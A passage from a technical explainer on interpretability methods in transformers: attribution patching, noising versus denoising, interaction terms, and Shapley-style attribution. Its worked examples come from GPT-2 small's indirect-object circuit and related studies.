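with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It replaces everything after the component with a straight line that has the right slope at the clean activation. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes the paths through later components, but it assumes again that those components respond linearly.

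The linear approximation fails when the clean activation sits on a flat part of a curve and the corrupted one does not. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 8 higher than the second's. The first position's weight is 0.9997, and its slope with respect to the score difference is about 0.0003. If patching lowers the difference by 10, to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.003, but it actually falls by 0.88. Similarly, if a patch raises a GeLU neuron's input from −4 to 2, its activation rises by 1.95, but the gradient predicts a tiny decrease.

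*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found many such errors in Pythia-12B, especially for the queries and keys that feed directly into the softmax. The paper's improved method, AtP*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

AtP* also addresses errors that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by just 3%, the estimated total falls to 0.013, and an important component may rank far too low. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. An accidental cancellation is unlikely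 to occur in all of them, but the method requires one backward pass for each layer.

Kramár and colleagues judged these methods by how quickly they lead a researcher to the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and AtP* did better still. They did not test how close the estimates come to the true effect sizes. This matters little for a search, because the researcher can patch the top candidates properly and discard false alarms. It is harder to recover a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero. They offer a statistical check for such misses that patches random groups of components, but its estimates are unbiased only if the components don't interact. They also warn that gradients may work less well for whole layers than for neurons or heads, since patching a layer makes a larger change, over which the model's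 response can curve more.

Hanna and colleagues borrowed a different remedy, integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, compute the gradient at each blend, and use the average:

$$(c' - c)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial c}\bigg|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Five blends ($m = 5$) were enough in practice. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced scores gives a predicted fall of 0.75, which is much closer to the true fall of 0.88 than the earlier estimate of 0.003.

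The whole prompt changes along the way, so the method estimates a slightly different quantity than patching one component does. With many small steps, it would give each input of the AND and OR networks an effect of one half, which matches neither the noising nor the denoising result.

Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, scores from integrated gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching effects, higher than plain attribution patching on every task. But Hanna and colleagues found that both methods made large errors in estimating the size of effects, and that plain attribution patching ranked the full set of connections more accurately. Integrated gradients did better mainly among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for finding a circuit.

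Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuits. They corrupted every connection outside each circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On subject-verb agreement, plain attribution patching produced circuits that failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because it missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Integrated gradients avoided this. On the Mary and John task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by true patching quickly passed 80%.

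However, true patching did not always find the best circuit. When the task was to name a word's category, one version of integrated gradients found a circuit that fully matched the model's performance, while neither circuit based on true patching did. Even if we measure each connection exactly, we still don't know how a set of them will behave together.

### Choosing the corruption, the metric and the replacement

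A patching result describes the difference between two prompts, so changing the corrupted prompt can change which components are identified. In the running example, the correct answer is the first name mentioned. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both the correct name and its position. Swapping the two names throughout the sentence changes the correct name but not its position. Replacing the giver's name with a third name removes the repetition that the task depends on.

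Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of which names to corrupt affects the results of patching. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted only the second mention of the giver, they detected at most one of GPT-2 small's three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead corrupted the first mentions of both names, they detected all three with almost every variant of patching.

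Random noise caused problems here too. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The S-inhibition heads normally steer that attention. Restoring them fully repaired the logit difference when the repeated name had been replaced with another real name, but only about half of it when noise had been added, so the noise had apparently also disrupted the name movers in some other way.

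The choice of metric can also hide components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head that suppresses that answer could lower its probability by at most 0.03. As a result, they missed one of the two negative name movers when they used probability as the metric. When they replaced all the names, the probability was 0.0005 and they missed both, although the logit difference still revealed them.

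Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it can make damage to the model look like partial recovery. In the corrupted run, the wrong name's logit is usually much higher than the correct name's, and a patch that merely damages the model will shrink that gap. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

The result of an ablation also depends on the chosen replacement value. Suppose each signal in the AND network is present on half of all prompts. A second network that computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1.5)$ also outputs 1 when both signals are present and 0 otherwise, so the two networks agree on every natural input. If both signals are present and we replace $u$ with its average, 0.5, the first network's output falls from 1 to 0.5, and the second's falls to 0. Replacing $u$ with its value on a random prompt would instead reduce the output by 0.5 on average in both networks.

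Trained models show similar sensitivity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite work, including Miller and colleagues (2024), in which evaluations of the same kind of circuit varied widely with the ablation method, the prompts and the sample of data. An effect size is therefore incomplete without its replacement value.

### States the model would never produce

The average of 0.5 caused a problem because no prompt ever produces it. Patching from a real prompt avoids impossible values for a single component, but it can still create impossible combinations of values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$. Take the first neuron's value from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, r)$. The patched point $(r, r)$ is about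 $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside almost any natural region, unless the region is a box aligned with the neurons.

They also tested three common intervention methods, including some that patch a direction within a layer, and found that all three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

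The unnatural part of a patched activation is harmless if the later layers ignore it. But it can also activate neurons that play no part in the normal computation. Grant and colleagues built a network of three ReLU neurons that outputs class A when the sum of their activations is positive. Natural examples of class A activate the first or the second neuron, and no natural example activates the third. They then shifted two examples of class B by the average difference between the classes, a common way to test whether that difference controls the answer. Both examples flipped to class A, which appeared to confirm that it does, but in one of them the entire score came from the third neuron.

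In an extended version of the same network, the patch gave the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it gave a third class that the unpatched network would not have chosen. Testing only the first set of contexts would have missed this. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations lie from natural ones and repeating the test in varied contexts. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they argue that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

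If every natural prompt supplies both signals or neither, the AND and OR networks give the same output on all natural prompts. Patching can distinguish them only by creating a state in which one signal is present without the other. The result is true of the weights and predicts what would happen if another intervention removed one signal, but that state never occurs on natural text.

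## How much of a patched effect is interaction with other components?

Noising and denoising can give very different results for the same component. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, restoring the clean output of head 9.9, a name mover, in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in a clean run (noising) lowers it by only 0.294. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the gap of 2.281 is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. For other heads in the circuit, interaction accounts for almost all of the noising effect.

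### Treatments, mediators and indirect effects

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* takes its terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the different ways a cause produces its effect. Suppose a training course raises people's wages, partly because it gives them a certificate. The course is the treatment, the wage is the outcome, and the certificate is the mediator. In activation patching, the treatment is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the outcome is the logit difference, and the mediator is the patched component.

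Let $c$ and $c'$ be the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Let $r$ and $r'$ be everything else that reaches the same point of the residual stream on each prompt, and let $Y(r,c)$ be the resulting logit difference. The clean run gives $Y(r,c)$ and the corrupted run gives $Y(r',c')$. Noising gives $Y(r,c')$ and denoising gives $Y(r',c)$.

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

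$$P = Y(r',c) - Y(r',c')$$

In the wage example, this is what the certificate alone would add to the wage of someone who never took the course. Noising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect,

$$N = Y(r,c) - Y(r,c')$$

which corresponds to what someone who did take the course would lose without the certificate. If employers pay more for the certificate when its holder also has the skills, $N$ is larger than $P$. Subtracting one from the other gives

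$$N - P = Y(r,c) - Y(r,c') - Y(r',c) + Y(r',c') = I$$

The right-hand side is the usual interaction formula, with the component as one input and everything around it as the other. So noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction, $N = P + I$, and denoising measures the pure effect alone.

Calling the denoising effect "pure" assumes that the corrupted run is the baseline. An analyst who started from the clean run could equally call the noising effect pure and say that denoising includes the interaction with its sign reversed. The names are not standard either. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "natural indirect effect" in Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition is the denoising quantity, while the noising quantity is called the "total indirect effect" elsewhere in statistics.

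The full difference between the two prompts splits into three parts:

$$Y(r,c) - Y(r',c') = P + B + I$$

$B = Y(r,c') - Y(r',c')$ is the effect of changing everything except the component. Mediation analysts call $B$ the pure direct effect, meaning the effect that does not pass through this component. In direct logit attribution, "direct" instead means "not through any later component".

### Every component has a bypass

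A component can interact in this way only if information about the prompt also reaches the later layers by another route, called its bypass. A transformer always provides such a route, because the residual connection adds each component's output to the existing stream. An MLP layer's bypass is the stream it reads, which continues alongside the layer's output. An attention head's bypass is the stream before its layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. In Pythia's parallel layers, it also includes the MLP output.

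In a plain feed-forward network, which has no residual stream, patching a whole layer's clean output into the corrupted run would reproduce the clean prediction exactly, and the reverse patch would reproduce the corrupted one. Both measures would equal the total change, and the interaction would be zero. A transformer adds each component's output to the residual stream, which lets researchers list the outputs separately but also means that a patched output can interact with the others.

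### What determines its size

Let $\Psi$ be the function that the later layers compute, from the stream just after the component to the logit difference. Between the two prompts, the component's output moves by $\delta_M = c - c'$ and its bypass by $\delta_B = r - r'$. The four runs evaluate $\Psi$ at the corners of a parallelogram with these two sides. Starting from the corrupted stream $z'$, define

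$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

The noising effect is the change in $g$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 with $t = 1$, and the denoising effect is the same change with $t = 0$. Their difference is therefore the integral of the mixed second derivative of $g$ over the unit square, which is the averaged-curvature formula $\delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B$. Replacing the average with the largest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram gives a bound:

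$$|I| \;\le\; \|\delta_M\| \; \|\delta_B\| \; \max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

The last factor is the largest second derivative, in absolute value, along any direction of unit length. If the later layers are affine over the parallelogram, this factor is zero and so is the interaction. Otherwise, halving both changes divides the bound by four. GeLU, softmax and layer normalisation are smooth, so the result applies to ordinary transformers.

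Nobody can yet use this to show, without measuring it, that a particular interaction in a large model is small. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) objects that "locally affine" remains a qualitative condition, and derives a limit on how strongly an attention head's output can respond to a change in one token's key or value. The limit held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a version computed from the weights alone was too loose by four to six orders of magnitude after a single layer. Khemais did not extend the limit across several layers.

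### How often the two measures disagree

If no component interacted with its bypass, noising and denoising would rank components identically. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two rankings of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, but only 0.15 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium. The lowest correlation was 0.10, in GPT-2 XL on the Greater-Than task. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32.

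A correlation near zero may overstate the disagreement. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and if most of them do almost nothing on a given task, their order is close to arbitrary under either measure. A high correlation doesn't prove additivity either, since interactions could scale every effect by a similar factor. But the contrast between tasks shows that a researcher can't assume in advance that the choice of measure doesn't matter.

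Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns short hand-written programs into network weights. Interaction was close to zero throughout 99 of the 129 programs. Tracr gives each intermediate variable its own directions in the residual stream, which may explain the low interaction. Networks like these would make noising and denoising look more interchangeable than they are in a trained language model.

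### What each measure misses

The most detailed evidence comes from the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had labelled the heads by function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the same template but used three new names, all different. The table shows seven of the 26 circuit heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect $P$ | Interaction $I$ | Noising effect $N$ |
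|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Noising understates the importance of the name movers. Denoising ranks them as the top three of all 144 heads, but noising ranks head 9.9 twelfth and head 9.6 third from last, which wrongly suggests that 9.6 harms the prediction. Four backup heads that behave like name movers also drop, from ranks between 4 and 12 under denoising to ranks between 15 and 128 under noising.

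Nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high, in 19th place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for these heads' signal to operate on. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so later heads have no "Mary" to copy, wherever the restored signal directs their attention. Head 9.9 doesn't need "Mary" in the prompt, because its clean output already carries the name. Only noising finds the nine heads reliably, a pattern Chen and colleagues label AND.

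These figures are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the average effect. The averages are precise because there are so many pairs, but they may describe few individual prompts well.

### Patching several components together

So far, the interaction has been between one component and everything around it. To find out which components are involved, a researcher has to patch several at once. Let $Y(S)$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt when every component in the set $S$ has its corrupted output, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the clean run. For two components,

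$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\}) = N(A) + N(B) + X(A,B)$$

where the cross-interaction is $X(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$. It equals the change in either component's noising effect once the other has been ablated. Because it describes losses, its sign is the opposite of the one used for $I$. The AND network has a cross-interaction of −1, since ablating either input already does all the damage, and the OR network has +1.

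For a larger set $C$, each group $T$ of two or more members adds a term of its own:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} N(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} X(T)$$

$$X(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

The alternating signs subtract from each group's joint effect whatever the smaller groups within it already account for. Summing the terms over all groups cancels every $Y(R)$ except $Y(\emptyset)$ and $Y(C)$. Replacing each $N(M)$ with $P(M) + I(M)$ splits the joint effect further into pure effects, each component's interaction with its bypass, and cross-interactions.

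The expansion is exact for any model because it only reorganizes $2^n$ measurements on $n$ components, but taking that many measurements is often impractical. The 26 heads of the circuit form 325 pairs, but the expansion has more than 67 million interaction terms. Measuring only the pairs can miss higher-order interactions. For example, if any one of three signals is enough to produce an output of 1, ablating one or two of them doesn't change the output, so every single effect and every pairwise term is zero. Ablating all three lowers the output by 1, and the three-way term accounts for the whole drop. Two of the signals interact only when the third is already absent.

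*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) independently used the same expansion on the Mary and John task. Ablating the name movers together with their backups did 1.30 units of damage, while the separate effects summed to 0.67. Ablating a random set of the same number of heads was roughly additive, so the number of heads does not by itself explain the excess.

### Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit

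The expansion works for groups of components as well as single ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treated the 26 circuit heads as one component and the other 118 heads as another, and replaced each group's outputs with those from the corrupted prompts.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects added, ablating all the heads would cost 6.19. It costs 3.68, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. With their more precise figure of −2.52, the sum is

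$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67$$

which matches the measured value up to rounding. The order of the two larger losses is not an accident of averaging, because ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 other heads thus have opposite effects in the two settings, so no single number can describe their contribution in both. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been ablated. If the intact logit difference is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, ablating every head leaves it near zero, as expected, since no head can then bring either name to the last position. Ablating only the circuit leaves it at about −1.2, because the remaining heads push towards "John".

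The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that supply its signal. It is largest between heads 8.6 and 5.5. The effects of ablating each alone, 1.214 and 1.082, sum to 2.30, but ablating both has an effect of about 1.79, because part of what each head contributes depends on the other.

A positive cross-interaction may suggest that two heads back each other up, but it can also occur because one head does more harm when the other is working. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, even though the two kinds of head do different jobs. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 falls by half, from 1.25 to 0.62.

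A head's interaction with its bypass, $I$, is an even less reliable guide to its role. Three backup heads with negative $I$ have almost no cross-interaction with the name movers, so these heads do not compensate for the name movers. Another backup head, 10.2, has an $I$ of only −0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

### Interactions between MLP layers

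Most of these measurements concern attention heads, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. They replaced each layer's output with its average over prompts whose starting year ends in 01, and measured the average logit of the valid year endings minus that of the invalid ones.

Ablating layer 1 (counting from zero) lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This excess is the cross-interaction between the two layers. The cross-interaction was also positive for layers 2 and 3, at 0.134, but it was negative between layer 0 and each of the three later layers, ranging from −0.29 to −0.39.

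An earlier study of this circuit described the layers mostly as a chain, with each using the results of those before it. A pure chain should give only negative cross-interactions, since ablating an early layer already spoils the input to later ones. The positive values suggest that layer 2 partly does the same work as layers 1 and 3. The signs were the same when the replacement outputs came from individual prompts instead of an average. But no one had independently labelled these layers' functions, so this interpretation is less secure than the one for the attention heads.

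There is little evidence from other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Khemais ablated one attention head and one MLP layer, separately and together, on three Mary-and-John-style prompts. The interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed sizes of the separate effects. In five small transformers trained on an artificial task, interactions within a block and interactions between blocks often partly cancelled, so the overall interaction can be small even when these are larger. The median sizes were 0.31 logits within blocks and 0.59 between blocks, but the median total was only 0.30.

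*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions between pairs of individual MLP neurons over 16 prompts, using 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were between neurons in late layers, at most two layers apart. The sum of the pairwise terms on each prompt correlated only weakly with the shortfall in the single-neuron effects (0.20 and 0.18). The paper treats this as support for ranking neurons by their separate effects, but we would expect the same result if larger groups of neurons caused the shortfall.

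### When effects nearly add

A later experiment found very little interaction in one part of the Mary and John circuit. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether a name mover's effect depends on an S-inhibition head's output. They set the name mover's output to chosen values, once with the S-inhibition head's clean output and once with a replacement. In a typical run, the interaction was 0.007 logits, or 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect. The largest single value in a run was typically 17% of that effect. On 24 new prompts from eight templates, the median interaction for every template was below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect.

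This is compatible with the large interaction of head 9.9, because Kadu and colleagues changed one S-inhibition head at a time, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed everything that bypasses the name mover. An effect can be stable under the smaller change and collapse under the larger one, as expected from the curvature bound. Forcing the name mover's output also excludes the S-inhibition heads' main route, which is through the name movers' attention. Kadu and colleagues state this restriction, and they call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive.

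Their paper explains why patching one component at a time on a single prompt can't settle such questions. Suppose component $A$ outputs a number $a$, normally $a_0$, and a later component $B$ responds with $b = ma + k$. Patching $A$ lets $B$ recompute, so $b - ma - k$ stays at zero. Patching $B$ leaves $A$ alone, so $a - a_0$ stays at zero. The interaction term

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - k)$$

is therefore zero in every such experiment, however large its coefficient. The blind spot grows with the number of components. Among all cubic formulas for the output, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions undetermined with two components connected in this way, and 71% with five.

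Real connections between components are not exactly linear, and single patches detected at least some of an interaction of this kind in all 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. But in 171 of those runs, the mean-square contribution of the interaction term to the measured effect would have been more than ten times as large if both components had been patched at once.

### Remove the interaction or report it?

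One response is to choose a measure or an experiment without interactions, but this can hide heads that noising would otherwise detect. Using only denoising removes $I$ by definition, and with it nearly every sign of the heads that detect the repeated name. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the corrupted prompts closer to the clean ones by swapping names for similar ones, the interactions shrank sharply and the two rankings nearly agreed. But noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which it had previously ranked second. Patching larger or smaller units doesn't help in general, because a group of heads still has a bypass, and a single neuron's bypass includes all the other neurons in its layer.

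Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result, as some epidemiologists do. A researcher who has already run both noising and denoising can calculate it by subtraction. A large interaction is a sign that the component's measured importance depends on the prompt or on the state of other components, and that a search which scores components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. This is good advice even though the sign of an interaction doesn't identify its cause. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs in GPT-2 small only because Wang and colleagues had already established what the heads do, partly by ablating them in groups. Few other circuits have components whose functions are already known, and where functions are spread over many components, an interaction may reflect several relationships at once.

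*Slaying the Hydra* tries to account for interactions in its search by scoring sets of heads instead of single heads. It can also hold some later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate. In the Mary and John circuit, ordinary noising gave the name movers as a group an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Averaging over many such sets of heads gave the name movers 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

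The practical gain was much smaller. Across five tasks in each of three models, the researchers scored how much of a behaviour disappeared when they removed the heads each method ranked highest, with extra weight on small sets. With one fixed configuration per model, the new method averaged 0.65 out of 1, against 0.64 for noising each head separately. Holding all eligible later heads at their clean values lowered the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The new method's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where the search took about 15 minutes instead of 97. Single-head noising scores can therefore be nearly as good for choosing which heads to remove, even when they poorly estimate each head's contribution.

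## Can a single component's contribution be defined at all?

Ablating the 118 heads outside the Mary and John circuit either lowers or raises the logit difference, depending on whether the circuit is intact. A researcher who calls either effect "the contribution" of those heads therefore has to specify which other components were intact. Dividing a total effect into shares for each component also requires a rule for allocating effects that no component produces alone.

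A component's contribution can be called "ill-defined" for three different reasons. First, its effect may be definite in every context but differ between contexts. Stating the context solves only this problem. Second, a joint effect may have no unique division among the components that produce it, so dividing it requires a convention. Third, the experiments run so far may fit several accounts of the network, and choosing between them requires further experiments that could rule some out.

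### Averaging over all orders

The best-known rule for dividing a joint effect is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its players. To apply it to a network, we ablate every component, then restore them one at a time and credit each with the change in the output that restoring it causes. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of restoration.

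Let $F(S)$ be the output when only the components in the set $S$ are working, minus the output when none are. With $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ return before $i$ does.

Restoring the two inputs one at a time raises the output by 1 only at the second step in the AND network and only at the first step in the OR network. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of one half in both networks.

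| Measure | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $u$ when $v$ is absent | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of $u$ when $v$ is present | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of $u$ | ½ | ½ |

The shares now add up to the total change of 1, unlike the effects measured by noising or denoising. But they no longer show whether the output needs both signals or just one. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour by removing one input needs to know this.

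The case for the Shapley value rests on four properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out in a survey of attribution methods:

- The shares add up to the total effect.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every context get equal shares.
- A component that never changes the output gets nothing.
- If the output is a weighted sum of two quantities, each component's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two.

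Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. Take a function that equals 1 if every member of some group $T$ is working, and 0 otherwise. Components outside $T$ never change it, so they get nothing, and the members are interchangeable, so each gets $1/|T|$. Any $F$ is a weighted sum of such functions. Its weights $c_T$ are the separate effects and interaction terms of the components, measured from the fully ablated state. The last property then fixes every share:

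$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \,\ni\, i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

The rule divides each interaction equally among its components. Each of two components therefore gets its separate effect plus half the interaction, which comes to $½$ for both AND ($0 + ½$) and OR ($1 - ½$).

This is also the average of a head's denoising and noising effects, if we treat the head as one component and everything that bypasses it as the other. Name mover 9.9 would get 1.43, and S-inhibition head 8.6 would get 0.60. The averages don't show that head 9.9 matters mostly under denoising and head 8.6 only under noising.

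### What the shares depend on

The four properties make the division unique only after the analyst has made several other choices, including the reference state. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1x_2$, which matches the AND network's output for inputs of 0 and 1. Each input gets half of the output at $(1,1)$ when the reference is $(0,0)$, but the second input gets all of it when the reference is $(1,0)$, because the first input has not changed. Similarly, if a corrupted prompt already supplies one of the two signals, patching would attribute the whole effect to the other.

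The shares also depend on what counts as a component. If any one of three signals is enough to produce an output of 1, each gets one third. If an analyst treats two of them as a single component, that component and the third signal each get one half, so the third signal's share rises although the network is the same. The MLP layers of GPT-2 small can count as 12 components or as 36,864 neurons, and the choice may change the shares of the attention heads.

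Giving up one of the properties also allows other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other components. It agrees with the Shapley value for two components, but can differ for three. Suppose the output is 1 when three signals are all present and 0 otherwise. Each signal then makes a difference only when the other two are both present, which is one of their four possible combinations. Each signal's share is therefore a quarter, and the shares add up to three quarters of the effect.

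Whether two components interact at all can depend on the scale used to measure the output. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) considers a model whose output is 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ converts a logit into a probability. With $\beta = 10$, the logit is −15 with neither signal, −5 with one and 5 with both, so each signal adds exactly 10. The probabilities are almost 0, 0.007 and 0.993, which is nearly an AND. The interaction is therefore zero in logits and 0.98 in probability. A claim that two components act additively needs a stated scale, and a result for the logit difference does not necessarily hold for probabilities.

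### The cost of computing shares

An exact Shapley value requires the output for every combination of components. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 components. Beyond that, researchers average over a random sample of orders, which gives an unbiased estimate.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used sampling to score the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is roughly the image model's counterpart of a neuron. To reduce computation, they counted further removals as having no effect once the model's accuracy had fallen below a threshold, and they concentrated the sampling on filters close to the cut-off for the top 100. Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to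 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

This is good evidence that the scores identify important filters, but it tests the ranking of the filters rather than the size of their shares. Each share is also an average that includes many badly damaged versions of the model. When 144 heads are added back in random order, about half of the others are still missing, on average, when a given head is added. A Shapley value therefore partly reflects how a head behaves in networks that never run in practice, and it can differ greatly from the effect of ablating the head in the intact model.

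### Reporting more than one number

Interaction indices extend the Shapley value to groups of components. The Shapley–Taylor index, for instance, can assign the AND network's whole output to the pair and nothing to either input alone. For the OR network, it gives 1 to each input and −1 to the pair. This restores the distinction between the two networks. However, GPT-2 small's heads form 10,296 pairs, and a list of pairs can still mislead if larger groups interact.

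Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show this with a function of three inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, knowing one or two of them doesn't help predict the output. Some interaction indices give every pair of inputs a score of zero, so an analyst who looks only at pairs misses the dependence. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of plus or minus one quarter, although no pair has any effect by itself.

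Aghilar and colleagues instead describe each component with three numbers: its smallest effect in any context, its effect when it is the only component present, and its largest effect in any context. These are 0, 0 and 1 for an input of the AND network, and 0, 1 and 1 for an input of the OR network.

They computed these values for ten heads of the Mary and John circuit by running all 1,024 combinations of working and ablated heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average. The effect of S-inhibition head 8.6 ranged from 0.32 to 1.82, depending on which of the other nine heads were working. The effect of name mover head 9.6 ranged from −1.21 to 0.19, so even its sign depended on the other heads. The pairwise results fit the heads' known roles. Induction and S-inhibition heads, which work in sequence, mostly reinforced each other, while duplicate-token and induction heads, which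 produce the same signal, substituted for each other.

Reporting a range is more honest than choosing one value from it, but a range is harder to estimate. With more components, a researcher can run only a sample of the contexts and may miss the extreme ones, which would make the smallest effect found too high or the largest too low.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Single-component measurements on the intact model may not show that a component can take over when another fails. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when a primary component works and 0 when an experimenter has removed it. A backup has activation $a_b$, an irrelevant component has activation $a_n$, and both activations are normally 1. The score for the right answer is

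$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

In the intact model, $q = 1$ and the score is 1 whatever the backup does. The backup and the irrelevant component have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so any importance score based on these three measurements must rate them equally. But once the primary component is removed, ablating the backup lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

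For values of 0 and 1, the formula is a logical OR of $q$ and $a_b$. The Shapley value would give the primary component and the backup one half each, because it also counts the contexts where the primary is missing. Whether the backup "contributes" depends on whether the question is about the intact model's prediction or about the model's ability to make that prediction after the primary fails.

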